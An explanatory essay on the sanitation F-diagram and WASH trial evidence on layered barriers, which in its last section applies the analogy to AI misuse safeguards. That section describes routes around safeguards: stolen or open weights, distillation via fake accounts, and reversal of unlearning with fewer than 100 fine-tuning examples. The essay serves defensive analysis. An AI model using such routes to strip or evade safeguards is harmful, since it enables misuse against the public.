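# The F-diagram as a model for AI misuse safeguards: do layered, independent barriers carry over from sanitation to software?

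## What is the F-diagram, and what does a barrier do in it?

The F-diagram shows how disease passes from one person's faeces to another person's mouth. The routes have names that begin with F (fluids, fingers, flies, fields and food), and the diagram marks places on each route where a barrier, such as a latrine or soap, can stop the disease. Engineers and health workers in water, sanitation and hygiene (WASH) have used it to plan their work for more than sixty years.

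AI misuse is when someone uses an AI model to try to cause harm, and a safeguard is any measure meant to stop them, such as making the model refuse. If safeguards are barriers in the sense of the F-diagram, the protection from several of them may add up, as it should with layers of sanitation. Whether it does depends above all on whether the safeguards fail independently.

### Disease and dose

A person catches a faecal-oral disease by swallowing a pathogen from someone else's faeces. The pathogen multiplies and leaves in the new host's faeces, and the cycle repeats. Cholera, typhoid, hepatitis A and dysentery all spread this way, as do most of the diarrhoeal diseases that kill small children. *Introduction of the Personal Domain in Water Sanitation and Hygiene* (Jensen, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) puts deaths from diarrhoeal disease at about 1.57 million a year, a third of them among children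 under five.

Swallowing one microbe is usually not enough to cause infection. Reed (2014), in *Preventing the transmission of faecal-oral diseases*, defines the infectious dose, or ID50, as the number of pathogens each person must swallow for half of a population to become infected. It is 10 to 100 organisms for giardiasis and bacillary dysentery, a thousand to a hundred million for cholera, and up to a billion for typhoid. People who are very young, old, malnourished or already ill can be infected by smaller doses. Many infected people never feel ill but still pass the pathogen on. With cholera, only one infected person in 30 to 50 feels ill.

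Dose matters because few barriers stop every organism. Suppose a barrier cuts what a child swallows from a million organisms to a hundred thousand. That may help against cholera, but it probably does nothing against dysentery, because the child still swallows a thousand times the upper estimate of its infectious dose.

### The drawing of 1958

The F-diagram goes back to Wagner and Lanoix's *Excreta Disposal for Rural Areas and Small Communities* (1958), a World Health Organization (WHO) manual for rural sanitation workers. Wagner and Lanoix borrow from Anderson and Arnstein a list of six things a disease needs to spread: a causative agent, a reservoir where it lives, a way out of the reservoir, a way to reach a new host, a way into that host, and a susceptible host. Removing any one of the six stops transmission.

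One part of Wagner and Lanoix's drawing shows the channels that lead from excreta to a new host, and the other shows where a sanitation officer might put a barrier across them. They thought that water, food and milk would matter most in some places, flies in others and direct contact in others. Because a mixture was most likely, they told the sanitary worker to "guard against all modes of transmission". Yet they set only one technical aim, which was to isolate faeces so completely that nothing infectious in them could reach anyone. Isolating faeces guards against every mode only because every channel in the drawing starts with excreta.

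They cited West Virginia as evidence, where deaths from typhoid and paratyphoid fell by two thirds after a privy-building campaign and eventually reached zero. They added that other sanitary conditions had probably improved at the same time. Separating the effects of such simultaneous improvements has remained difficult in sanitation research.

### The routes, and what closes them

Later versions of the diagram differ in how many Fs they include. *The ‘F’ Diagram*, a poster by Reed, Skinner and Shaw, adds floors and floods to the usual five and lists the measures that can block each route.

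*Fluids* means mainly drinking water. Excreta seep or wash into a well or a river, and people drink the water or cook with it. A household or a water authority can keep faeces away from the source and protect the source itself. Failing that, people can treat the water and then carry and store it safely.

*Fingers* pick up faecal matter at the toilet or when a parent cleans a child, and carry it to the mouth or to food. Handwashing blocks this route early if done after defecation, or late if done before cooking or eating.

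*Flies* land on excreta and then on food. People can cover the food or control the flies. A latrine also helps control flies, because houseflies breed in scattered human faeces but rarely in latrines.

*Fields* stands for soil and crops. Feet carry contaminated earth indoors, small children eat it, and vegetables grow in it. The early measure is to keep faeces off the land, and the late one is to peel and wash the produce. Drainage helps where floods spread excreta over the ground.

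Fingers, flies, water and soil can all contaminate *food*. Some bacteria also multiply on food left in the warm, so a trace at noon can become an infectious dose by evening. An earlier barrier that lets only a few organisms past may therefore protect people less than the percentage it blocks suggests. The barriers for food itself are careful cooking, storage and reheating.

### Primary and secondary barriers

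Curtis, Cairncross and Yonli (2000), in *Domestic hygiene and diarrhoea*, distinguish primary from secondary barriers, a distinction they take from Bateman and that most of the field now uses. A primary barrier keeps faecal matter from entering the environment. Examples are latrines, sewers, burial, and washing hands after contact with stools. A secondary barrier stops pathogens already in the environment from multiplying or reaching a new host. Examples are boiling or chlorinating water, controlling flies, and cooking food thoroughly. Hand-washing can be either, depending on when a person does it.

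The distinction helped hygiene campaigns choose which practices to promote. Campaigns of the time urged dozens of them, from covering water jars to combing hair, and nobody could follow them all. When researchers in Guatemala asked mothers to wash their hands on every recommended occasion, the mothers had to do it 32 times a day on average, which took an extra hour and 20 more litres of water. Curtis and colleagues argued that campaigns should choose the primary barriers, because all these pathogens come from stools. If stools never enter the place where a child lives, there is little left for later barriers to stop, whereas a later barrier blocks only its own route.

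The data partly supported this. In Burkina Faso, leaving children's stools on the ground or throwing them on a heap was associated with a 50% higher risk of a child being hospitalised with diarrhoea, compared with putting them in a latrine. A study in Sri Lanka found a 54% higher risk of diarrhoea with unsafe disposal. Programmes that promoted hand-washing with soap reported reductions in diarrhoea of between 27% and 89%, but few of them separated washing after the toilet from washing before meals, so they cannot show which of the two was responsible. The evidence on food hygiene was limited, and Curtis and colleagues left open whether that means food matters less than other routes or only that such studies are hard to do.

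They also acknowledged a more serious weakness, which was that none of these studies had assigned latrines at random. Families who build a latrine may also be richer or more careful in general, and their children may be healthier for those reasons. The case for primary barriers therefore rested at least as much on the logic of the F-diagram as on the data.

### Series, parallel and a worked example

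Two barriers are in series when they are on the same route, so a pathogen has to get past both. Two routes are parallel when either one alone can carry the pathogen to the child. Two barriers fail independently when the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails.

In an invented example, a hundred organisms would reach a child each day without barriers, sixty in drinking water and forty on fingers. The family can afford barriers, each of which stops 90% of the organisms that reach it.

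| Barriers in place | By water | By fingers | Total reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A filter for the water | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| A filter, then boiling | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 |
| A filter, and hand-washing | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The 0.6 is an average, equal to six organisms in ten days. Filtering the water is worthwhile. Boiling it afterwards adds little, even though boiling works exactly as well as filtering, because only six organisms are left on that route. The same effort applied to the fingers route removes thirty-six.

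Sanitation engineers often state the strength of a barrier in logs. SSWM's *Multi-barrier approach* explains that one log is a 90% reduction and two logs a 99% reduction. The filter and boiling together give a two-log reduction on the water route, so anyone who tests only the water will report 99% success. The child's total exposure falls by only 59%, less than half a log, because pathogens also reach the child on fingers.

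The example also illustrates the argument for primary barriers. If a latrine holds back 90% of the organisms before the routes divide, six arrive by water and four by fingers. That total of ten is the same as the family got from a filter and hand-washing combined. One barrier at the source protects as well as one on every route, provided that everything harmful passes through that source. If the neighbours have no latrine, some of it does not, and Curtis and colleagues conceded that contamination from outside the home would still put a family at risk.

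A route can also become more important as others close. Once the family filters and boils its water, forty of the remaining 40.6 organisms arrive on fingers. Curtis and colleagues note that where sanitation already works well, as in industrialised countries, the purity of drinking water becomes relatively more important because less contamination reaches people by other routes.

The 0.6 in the table is correct only if the two barriers are independent, so that boiling stops nine tenths of whatever the filter let through, just as it would with any other water. Suppose instead that the filter and the kettle each work perfectly on nine days out of ten, but both go unused on the same tenth day, when the mother is away. Each is still a 90% barrier on its own, but together they let through all sixty organisms on that one day, an average of six a day. One barrier alone would let through the same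 number, so adding the second leaves the total at 46.

The number of organisms also does not translate directly into illness. Whether risk falls in proportion when one route closes and others stay open was already disputed in the 1980s. The infectious dose for dysentery is 10 to 100 organisms, so 46 and 40.6 are about equally bad, and only the drop to 10 brings the child to the bottom of that range. For cholera, even the full 100 organisms would rarely cause illness.

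### What the drawing leaves out

Most criticism of the F-diagram starts from the fact that real routes connect, unlike the two in the example. Budge, Ambelu and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental sanitation and the evolution of water, sanitation and hygiene*, write that pathogens move along interconnected pathways "far more nuanced" than the traditional diagram shows. They argue that where these diseases are always present, a programme that closes a single pathway is unlikely to improve health. They want programmes to consider drainage, solid waste and animal dung as well, and to focus more on whole communities than on single households.

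*Children Are Exposed to Fecal Contamination via Multiple Interconnected Pathways* (Wang, Moe and Teunis, 2018) attempts to measure how the pathways connect. Some earlier risk studies had looked at several pathways but assumed that they were independent. Wang, Moe and Teunis built a simulation of four neighbourhoods in Accra, Ghana, from 1,855 environmental samples and more than 500 hours of watching small children. They used it to follow *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates faecal contamination, through thousands of simulated days. Hands were the hub of the network, picking up microbes from floors, drains and soil and passing them to the mouth or to food. Food was the largest source of exposure overall.

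Because hands are a hub in the diagram, washing them partly closes several routes at once, which makes it worth more than its single place in the drawing implies. Dirty hands can also put back what an earlier barrier removed, and a barrier at the tap can't remove contamination that enters the water later. Jensen and colleagues saw this kind of recontamination in low-income households in Dhaka. They found *E. coli* in 58% of water samples from the communal taps and in 77% of samples from the cups and jugs that people drank from. Washed plates carried more *E. coli* than latrine doorknobs did.

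The classical F-diagram traces only human excreta, as FSN Network, a food security group, points out. Genetic tests in the Dhaka households indicated that 85% of the disease-causing *E. coli* in drinking vessels could have come from animals and birds. Jensen and colleagues call for more work before anyone relies on that figure. If it holds, even a perfect latrine would leave most of that contamination in place, and the case for concentrating on human stools would be weaker there than it looks from the diagram.

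WHO's *Guidelines on sanitation and health* (2018) replace the drawing WHO first published with a figure that begins with unsafe toilets, leaking pits and poor treatment, and shows these hazards interacting with one another as well as leading to a new host. The new figure still has many of the old elements, and an explanatory sheet hosted by SuSanA, a sanitation network, calls it "an updated F-diagram".

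The old version is in regular use elsewhere. It appears in an appendix to Sphere (2018), the handbook of minimum standards for humanitarian aid, and in a training module on the Ethiopian Ministry of Health's website. Despite their doubts, Jensen and colleagues describe it as a road map for finding where to interrupt transmission. Its main merit is probably that people remember it. Reed recommends it to engineers and health workers as a diagnostic tool, but warns against showing it to the public, who may find so many arrows confusing and do better with one or two clear messages.

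The diagram also supports the expectation that combining barriers prevents more disease than using one alone. Reed estimates that safe water, adequate excreta disposal and hand-washing may each reduce disease by only about 30%, but that all three together reduce it much more. Large randomised trials have since tested this expectation, with disappointing results.

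## Do barriers add up in sanitation?

### Three cups

Closing a route can prevent very little disease even if the route carries a large share of the pathogens. To show why, Briscoe (1984), in *Intervention studies and the definition of dominant transmission routes*, invented a bacterium with a simple dose-response curve:

chance of infection = 0.5 × log10(number of organisms swallowed)

The formula applies to doses of up to 100 organisms, the dose that infects everyone. Ten organisms infect half of the people who swallow them, and one infects nobody. Three groups of 100 volunteers drink from coloured cups, which represent transmission routes. The red cup holds 70 organisms, the blue cup holds 30 and the white cup holds none.

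| Cups each volunteer drinks | Organisms swallowed | Chance of infection | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue and white | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Red and white | 70 | 0.92 | 92 |
| Blue and white | 30 | 0.74 | 74 |

Briscoe then imagines two epidemiologists who can count cases but can't see into the cups. The first knows only about the top two groups. Taking away the blue cup prevented just eight cases, so the first concludes that blue matters little and nearly all the disease comes from red and white. The second compares the top group with the bottom one, sees that 74 cases remain without the red cup, and concludes that most of the disease comes from blue and white. When they combine their findings, they decide that white must be the main route, even though the white cup contains no bacteria.

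Briscoe calls their mistake the residual fallacy. They used the cases that remained after one route was closed to measure how much the other routes carried. Removing the red cup prevented 26 cases and left 74, so by that measure red carries about a third as much as the other cups, when it actually carries more than twice as much.

The mistake comes from the shape of the curve. Each tenfold cut in the dose prevents the same number of cases: going from 100 organisms to 10 prevents 50 cases, and going from 10 to 1 prevents another 50. How much a barrier helps therefore depends on which others are already in place. Closing the blue route cuts disease by 8% if it is closed first, from 100 cases to 92, but by 100% if it is closed after the red route, from 74 cases to none.

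On this curve, barriers on separate routes prevent more infections together than the sum of what each prevents alone. In the invented family, the child swallows sixty organisms a day in water and forty from fingers. Among a hundred such children, a 90% filter alone would prevent 17 infections and hand-washing alone would prevent 10, but the two together would prevent 50. Filtering and then boiling the water would prevent only 20.

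The starting level of contamination matters too. An 80% cut in exposure lowers the number of cases by 35% if people are initially exposed to a hundred organisms, and by 70% if they are initially exposed to ten. Briscoe concluded that the same water programme could do a lot of good in a fairly clean place and very little in a filthy one.

Real pathogens do not follow the formula exactly, but volunteer studies of cholera had found a roughly similar curve. Briscoe thought the fallacy had misled researchers in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. Cleaner drinking water had not reduced cholera much there, and some had concluded that the disease did not spread mainly by water. But a team found the bacterium in 7.8% of drinking-water samples and 12.9% of cooking-water samples, compared with 0.13% of food samples and 0.30% of hand rinses. Briscoe inferred that drinking water was the main route, and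 that people who stopped drinking dirty water probably still swallowed enough of it while bathing to fall ill. The share of samples containing a bacterium is only a rough guide to how much of it people swallow, so this evidence supports Briscoe's argument but does not prove it.

If closing one route sharply reduces disease, that route was the main one. John Snow could draw that conclusion in London in 1854, when cholera rates were far higher in households with polluted water than in those with clean water. A small reduction doesn't show which route matters most. If Briscoe was right, trials of one barrier at a time will underestimate the value of nearly every barrier, and a trial of several together should show a large effect.

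A decade later, VanDerslice and Briscoe (1995), in *Environmental Interventions in Developing Countries*, looked for this pattern in the Philippines. They used data on 2,355 infants in Cebu, whose families answered questions every two months for a year, along with tests of the families' water sources and a sanitary engineer's ratings of their neighbourhoods. They estimated that cutting the faecal bacteria in drinking water a hundredfold would reduce diarrhoea by 40% in neighbourhoods with better sanitation, but would make no difference in crowded, badly drained neighbourhoods with visible faeces.

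Briscoe's curve predicts this, but the study was observational, and earlier findings were mixed. Three earlier studies had found that better water helped less where sanitation was good. One of them followed cholera in four Philippine communities. The community with both improved water and improved sanitation had only marginally less cholera than the communities with just one of the two.

### The trials

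WASH Benefits, a pair of randomised trials in Bangladesh and Kenya, directly compared single barriers with combinations. The Bangladesh trial, reported in *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea* (Luby, Rahman and colleagues, 2018), enrolled 5,551 pregnant women in 720 clusters of neighbouring family compounds and randomly assigned each cluster to one of seven groups. One group received chlorine tablets and a lidded water container. Another received a latrine with two pits and a water seal, a potty, and a scoop for faeces. A third received hand-washing stations and soap, and a fourth received all of these. A fifth received food supplements for infants, a sixth received the supplements and everything else, and the control group received nothing. One and two years later, fieldworkers asked mothers whether their children had had diarrhoea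 in the past week.

*Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea* (Null, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports the Kenyan trial, which had much the same design, with 8,246 women in 702 clusters.

| Measures | Children with diarrhoea in the past week, Bangladesh | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| Water treatment | 4.9% | 27.7% |
| Sanitation | 3.5% | 26.5% |
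| Handwashing | 3.5% | 26.1% |
| All three | 3.9% | 26.1% |
| Nutrition | 3.5% | 25.5% |
| All three and nutrition | 3.5% | 28.4% |

In Bangladesh, sanitation and handwashing each reduced diarrhoea by about 40%, while water treatment had no statistically clear effect. Combining all three did no better than sanitation or handwashing alone. If each measure had cut diarrhoea by the same proportion with or without the others, the combination would have lowered the rate to about 1.9%, which is 1.6 percentage points below the rate with sanitation alone. Given the trial's margin of error, the combination's advantage over sanitation alone could have been at most 0.8 points. The estimates for the single measures are also uncertain, but the shortfall is large.

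Mothers knew which group they were in, and community workers visited every group except the controls. Some visited mothers may have under-reported diarrhoea to please the workers, which could explain why such different measures all ended up near 3.5%. But the families with chlorine also had regular visits, and they reported nearly as much diarrhoea as the controls. Luby and colleagues also found no difference between the groups in reports of bruises and scrapes, which none of the measures could prevent.

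None of the measures reduced diarrhoea in Kenya, alone or together. A third large trial, SHINE, enrolled 5,280 pregnant women in rural Zimbabwe (Humphrey, Mbuya and colleagues, 2018, *Independent and combined effects of improved water, sanitation, and hygiene*). According to *The gut microbiome and early-life growth*, its package of measures included a ventilated latrine, two hand-washing stations, soap, chlorine and a protected play space for the infant. Contreras and Eisenberg (2019) report in *Does Basic Sanitation Prevent Diarrhea?* that the package had no effect on diarrhoea, and *Growth, physical, and cognitive function in children who are born HIV-free* reports that it had none on children's growth. SHINE shows that several barriers together can fail, but it can't show whether several work better than one, because it delivered its sanitation, water and hygiene measures only as a package.

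In *Are there synergies from combining hygiene and sanitation promotion campaigns*, Briceño, Coville and colleagues (2017) had expected the campaigns' effects to multiply. They randomly assigned 181 rural wards in Tanzania to a sanitation campaign, a handwashing campaign, both or neither. The campaigns encouraged people to build latrines and wash their hands but offered no subsidies. A year after the campaigns ended, about 65% of households in the sanitation wards had an improved latrine, against 50% in the other wards, and handwashing had barely changed. Children's health did not improve in any group, and combining the campaigns added nothing to what each achieved alone.

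Luby and colleagues note that earlier reviews had also found no greater reduction in diarrhoea from combined measures than from single ones. They knew of only three trials that had compared the two directly, and none had found a significant advantage for the combination over the best single measure. A later meta-analysis by Wolf and colleagues (2022) concluded that WASH measures do reduce childhood diarrhoea on average in poor countries, but that results varied greatly between trials.

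The two WASH Benefits trials therefore need different explanations. Briscoe's curve could account for Kenya, where contamination may have been so heavy that even three barriers left children with a large dose. It does not fit Bangladesh. The curve predicts small effects from single barriers and a large effect from the combination, but two of the single barriers in Bangladesh had large effects and the combination brought no further benefit.

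### Five explanations

Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging infectious disease models to interpret randomized controlled trials*, list the factors that could have kept the trials from showing the expected benefits: completeness, coverage, compliance, conditions before the trials, and efficacy.

Completeness is the share of all transmission that occurs on routes with at least one barrier. The trials left much of the F-diagram open because their barriers did little about animals or about food contaminated before it reached the kitchen. In Bangladesh, *Improved Child Feces Management Mediates Reductions in Childhood Diarrhea* (Contreras, Islam and colleagues, 2024) found poultry droppings in about nine out of ten courtyards, whether or not the family had received a new latrine and a scoop. If animals are as important a source as the genetic tests in Dhaka suggested, children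 in these households were still swallowing many pathogens.

Coverage is the share of the population that has the barrier. The Bangladesh trial enrolled only compounds with a pregnant woman, about a tenth of the compounds in the area, and the rest went on as before. Low coverage particularly weakens primary barriers such as latrines, because a latrine mostly protects other people from its user's faeces. Contreras and Eisenberg point out that none of these household trials tested what sanitation does when most of a community has it.

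But low coverage doesn't explain everything. Even in a very dirty neighbourhood, a child whose family both treats its water and washes its hands should be better protected than a child whose family does only one of these.

Compliance, meaning whether people use what they receive, was high in Bangladesh. More than three quarters of households used each measure, and compliance was as high in the combined groups as in the single ones. But fieldworkers saw only 37% to 54% of small children in the sanitation groups use a latrine or potty, compared with 32% in the control group.

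In Kenya, compliance fell sharply between the first and second years. Among families with all three measures, the share with chlorine in their water fell from 42% to 19%, and the share with soap and water at a washing place fell from 78% to 19%. Visits from community workers became much less frequent over the same period, which may be why both habits lapsed. If so, the drop in visits was a common cause that made two barriers fail together. Access to an improved latrine fell only from 90% to 82%, because a plastic slab stays in place without encouragement. Still, Null and colleagues found no significant reduction in diarrhoea even in the first year, when most families had soap and water, so falling compliance can't fully explain the lack of effect.

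Existing conditions limit what a new barrier can add. Contreras and colleagues found that 96% of control households in Bangladesh already used a latrine with a slab, and two thirds had one flushed with water. They also found that much of the sanitation package's effect on diarrhoea came from changes in how families handled children's stools. Families with the package put their youngest child's stools into a latrine 76% of the time, against 24% for controls, and fewer of their older children defecated in the open. Each of these changes accounted for only a small part of the reduction in diarrhoea, between 0.5 and 2 percentage points. An earlier analysis of the same families had found that diarrhoea fell only among children in the households that community workers mainly targeted. Other households in the same compounds also got latrines but showed no measurable benefit, which suggests that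 the change in habits mattered more than the construction.

Efficacy is the share of transmission that a barrier stops on its own route when people use it properly. About 80% of the Bangladeshi families in the water group had chlorine in their water, yet the effect on diarrhoea was too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps chlorine did not kill the organisms that made the children ill, since it works less well against protozoa than against bacteria. Or perhaps chlorine worked, but little of the disease spread through drinking water. Brouwer and colleagues found that the trial's results fit either explanation and are compatible with almost any efficacy for chlorination from 4% to 98%.

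### Two barriers on one route

A follow-up to the Bangladesh trial suggests another explanation, that some of the barriers duplicated each other. Ercumen, Benjamin-Chung and colleagues (2019) tested stool from 7,187 children for parasitic worms about two and a half years after the measures began (*Effects of water, sanitation, handwashing and nutritional interventions on soil-transmitted helminth infections*). Hookworm infected 9.2% of children in the control group, 6.4% of those with water treatment, 7.0% with sanitation and 6.6% with all three measures.

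Ercumen and colleagues suggest that the latrines and the chlorine may have acted on the same transmission path. Latrines keep worm eggs out of water, and chlorine with a closed container deals with eggs and larvae that have got in. Either one might protect the same children from the same exposure.

A second barrier can still help when it is on the same route as the first. The trial's estimates imply that sanitation lets through 76% of infections and water treatment 69%. If they were independent barriers in series, together they should let through about 52%, and 4.8% of children should have hookworm. A shared route therefore does not by itself explain the lack of extra benefit. One possibility is that each barrier closed the water route almost completely, leaving the other almost nothing to stop, and the remaining infections came another way. If the water route carried a third of the disease,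 either barrier alone would prevent about a third, and so would both together. This explanation is plausible for hookworm because its larvae usually enter through the skin, and only one of the two common species can also infect people who swallow it.

The other possibility is that each barrier was imperfect and both missed the same infections, perhaps because they failed in the same households. Infection rates would be the same as if both barriers had worked but on a minor route, so a trial that reports only how much disease remained can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing whether barriers fail independently requires recording which infections each one misses.

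The hookworm evidence is weak because the trial was too small to compare combined with single measures reliably for such an uncommon infection, and the reduction from sanitation alone could have been chance. Overlap on the drinking-water path is unlikely to explain the diarrhoea results, because treating the water did so little for diarrhoea. Sanitation and handwashing may both have blocked some other path, such as the hands of mothers who clean up after small children, but no one has shown that they did.

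### When does transmission stop?

A barrier in one household also protects others, because a child who doesn't fall ill doesn't infect anyone else. Brouwer and colleagues built a mathematical model of the Bangladesh trial to account for this. In the model, infected people shed pathogens into the environment, where the pathogens gradually die. Other people pick some up and become infected, and people who recover can catch diarrhoea again. The pathogens spread by three routes: water, surfaces (including hands), and everything else, such as food and animals.

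Each route has a reproduction number, which is the average number of people one infected person would infect by that route if nobody had barriers and nearly everyone else were healthy. It equals the rate at which people shed pathogens into the route times the rate at which others catch them from it, divided by both the rate at which pathogens die and the rate at which people recover. The total reproduction number is the sum over all routes. The disease persists if the total is above 1, because each case then leads to more than one new case, and dies out if it is below 1.

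Brouwer and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of parameters against 17,187 observations of children to find values that fitted the trial. Their central estimates were 0.42 for water, 0.20 for surfaces and 0.48 for other routes, which add up to 1.10. Each is below 1, so no route could sustain the disease alone.

If everyone in the community had a perfect barrier on the water route, the total would fall from 1.10 to 0.68. Diarrhoea would eventually disappear, including the cases spread by hands and food, because too few people would be infected to sustain transmission by those routes.

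Now suppose only a few households had that barrier. Their members could still catch the disease by other routes, and if they did, they would still shed pathogens. In a simplified version of the model, where nobody has any other barriers, the total falls by 0.42 times the share of people protected.

| Share of people with the water route closed | New infections per case | People infected in the long run |
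|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 7% | 1.07 | 6.5% |
| 24% | 1.00 | None |
| 100% | 0.68 | None |

The second row uses the model's estimate of coverage in the trial, about 7%. Everyone benefits a little, but transmission continues, and about 4% of people in the protected households are still ill at any time. Even a perfect barrier on every route would not have stopped transmission at that coverage, because the total would still have been 1.02.

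Threshold effects like this are a second reason, separate from Briscoe's dose curve, why the last barrier can achieve more than the first. Suppose one measure lowers the total from 1.10 to 1.05 and a second lowers it to 0.99. Both remove about the same amount of transmission, but the disease dies out only after the second.

These estimates are uncertain. The reproduction number for water could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97, and another passage of the same paper gives slightly lower central values for water and surfaces. If water contributed only 0.05, blocking that route everywhere would leave a total reproduction number of 1.05, and the disease would continue to spread. Brouwer and colleagues therefore say that eliminating one route may not be enough, even though their central estimates imply that it would be.

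The total of 1.10 is also low because the model ties it to the share of people who are ill. Without barriers, the long-run share infected is 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number, so a community where 9% are ill must have an R near 1.10. By the same rule, Kenya's 27% would imply an R of about 1.37. If water carried the same proportion of transmission there, 71% of people would need a perfect water barrier, compared with 24% in Bangladesh. That is only a rough extrapolation, and the model treats all diarrhoea as a single infection to which nobody becomes immune. A particular pathogen may spread much more easily than this average.

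The model also does not explain why the combined group in Bangladesh did no better than the single ones. In the model, handwashing and chlorine close different routes, so a child with both should be ill less often than a child with one, even at 7% coverage. When Brouwer and colleagues compared each group with its own level of diarrhoea before the trial, they found a hint of this benefit, as the combined groups had improved more than the groups with single measures. But the groups' starting levels did not differ significantly, so this may be chance. The planned comparison, which found no extra benefit, is more reliable.

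### Would stronger barriers have worked?

Some researchers reply that the trials tested weak barriers, so their results should not count against sanitation in general. A chlorine tablet and a basin of soapy water are cheap, but they need daily effort from the family and don't change the rest of the neighbourhood. The rich countries that got rid of cholera and typhoid had piped water and sewers, which serve whole cities and require little effort from residents. Advocates of "transformative" WASH want programmes on that scale, to cut contamination from all important sources at once. Levy and Eisenberg argued for this in a 2019 comment, *Moving towards transformational WASH*.

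The trials partly support this reply. Null and colleagues describe their measures as technologically simple, and accept that they might have found a benefit with higher compliance or in a setting with worse sanitation at the start. They also report that compliance was at least as high as in most programmes, and that few programmes could afford to promote the measures more intensively. Their trial may therefore provide little evidence about sewers, but it is good evidence about what aid agencies usually deliver.

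The reply also has weaknesses. In Bangladesh, latrines and soap each cut diarrhoea by about 40% at low coverage, so simple barriers sometimes work. A critic could also fairly object that advocates can blame any failed trial on barriers that were too weak. To answer that objection, advocates would have to say in advance how far contamination must fall, and then measure it. Briceño and colleagues similarly recommend that large programmes check that people's behaviour has changed before looking for effects on health.

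In *A mechanistic modeling approach to assessing the sensitivity of outcomes*, Brouwer, Kraay and colleagues (2025) defined a strong enough programme more precisely. They simulated two hypothetical programmes, each of which halves the amount of diarrhoea. Without barriers, the reproduction number is 1.25 in both places, so stopping the disease requires removing a fifth of transmission.

| | First programme | Second programme |
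|---|---|---|
| People who already had an equivalent barrier | 25% | 0% |
| Coverage | 11% | 75% |
| Compliance | 75% | 50% |
| Completeness | 75% | 35% |
| Efficacy | 75% | 83% |
| Share infected without the programme | 6.4% | 20% |
| Share infected with the programme | 3.2% | 10% |

For a barrier that reduces people's exposure, the share of transmission removed is completeness times efficacy times the share of people who use the barrier. In the first setting, about 31% of people use one, counting those who had it already. With completeness and efficacy both at 0.75, the barrier removes about 17% of transmission, just short of the fifth required to end the disease. Doubling coverage from 11% to 22% would be enough, but getting every participant to comply would not, because so few people participate.

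The second programme removes only 11% of transmission. Extending it to everyone would raise that to about 15%, which is still not enough, because half the people would ignore the barrier and it acts on only 35% of transmission. Making the barrier fully effective would not be enough either. Raising compliance from 50% to 92% would end the disease, and so would adding barriers on other routes until all the barriers together covered 65% of transmission.

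Combining barriers is supposed to help because each barrier on a new route raises completeness, but completeness is only one factor in the product, along with coverage. In WASH Benefits, giving a family three barriers instead of one raised completeness for that family, but coverage stayed at a tenth of the community or less, so the effect on overall transmission was bound to be small.

The two programmes are invented, and real communities are less uniform than the model assumes. People who ignore one measure may live together or ignore the others as well. Completeness is the hardest of the factors to measure, and it changes with the pathogen. Norovirus, which spreads by many routes, was an important cause of diarrhoea at a study site in Nepal, but researchers did not detect it at a comparable site in India. Brouwer, Kraay and colleagues expect a barrier on a single route to do less good at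 the Nepalese site, even if people used it just as faithfully.

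## What are the routes and barriers in AI misuse?

We need a list of the routes to judge how complete a set of barriers is. In AI misuse, a dangerous capability in a model takes the place of faeces, such as the ability to help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A person who can do harm with that help takes the place of the new mouth. This use of the F-diagram is an analogy, not an established method. The best-known public accounts of AI safeguards instead picture the barriers as slices of cheese.

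### Five routes

Developers store a language model as a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it and train it further, so the routes differ mainly in who holds the weights.

On a *hosted service*, the developer keeps the model's weights on servers it controls, and users can only send requests and receive answers.

*Fine-tuning access* lets a customer train a private version of the model on their own examples. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but the new version may behave differently from the original.

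*Stolen weights* give a thief the whole model, to run on any machine powerful enough.

*Open-weight models* are those whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can download one, run it and alter it.

*Rival providers* are other companies whose hosted models have a similar capability. A user whom one company turns away can try the next.

Most open-weight models and all rival services come from other developers, so they resemble the neighbours' faeces in the F-diagram. Even perfect safeguards on a developer's own model would not close either route.

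The routes also connect, as they do in Accra and Dhaka. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one connection, called distillation. Someone opens accounts on a hosted service, sometimes thousands of fake ones, collects the model's answers and trains another model on them. The new model gains some of the original's capability but may have none of its safeguards. Capability taken from a hosted service can therefore become available again through a rival or an open-weight model.

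A person may also not need a model to cause harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its explainer on AI and biological risk that even non-experts could find the basic information for causing biological harm without AI. Safeguards on models don't block this route, just as latrines don't contain animal dung. But CSET was writing before today's models existed. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports tests in which Claude Fable 5 could have given a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere, so models probably now account for a larger share of the danger.

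### Barriers inside the model

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, sorts safeguards into three levels. Model-level safeguards change the model itself. System-level safeguards monitor or restrict its inputs and outputs. Societal-level safeguards act outside the developer's product, for instance by restricting who can buy laboratory supplies. The Forum wrote the taxonomy for biological misuse, but the levels fit other kinds of misuse too.

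The earliest model-level safeguard is filtering the training data. Before training starts, developers can remove dangerous material from the enormous collection of text the model will learn from. They can drop documents that contain certain terms, or train a small classifier to recognise dangerous documents by their content. If this works, the model never gains the capability and there is nothing for later barriers to block. The sanitation equivalent would be preventing the first person's infection, which would protect people better than any latrine.

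The Frontier Model Forum notes two difficulties with filtering: knowledge about pathogens also helps people develop vaccines, and a model may work out missing facts from harmless ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the government-backed International AI Safety Report, add that the datasets are too large for anyone to be sure of catching everything. They report early evidence that filtering prevents complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, better than simple ones, such as writing offensive text. This is plausible, since helping to develop weapons takes a lot of specialised knowledge, while writing offensive text takes little more than ordinary language.

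Developers can also try to make a finished model unlearn dangerous knowledge by training it further until it no longer produces that material. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this unlearning, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model.

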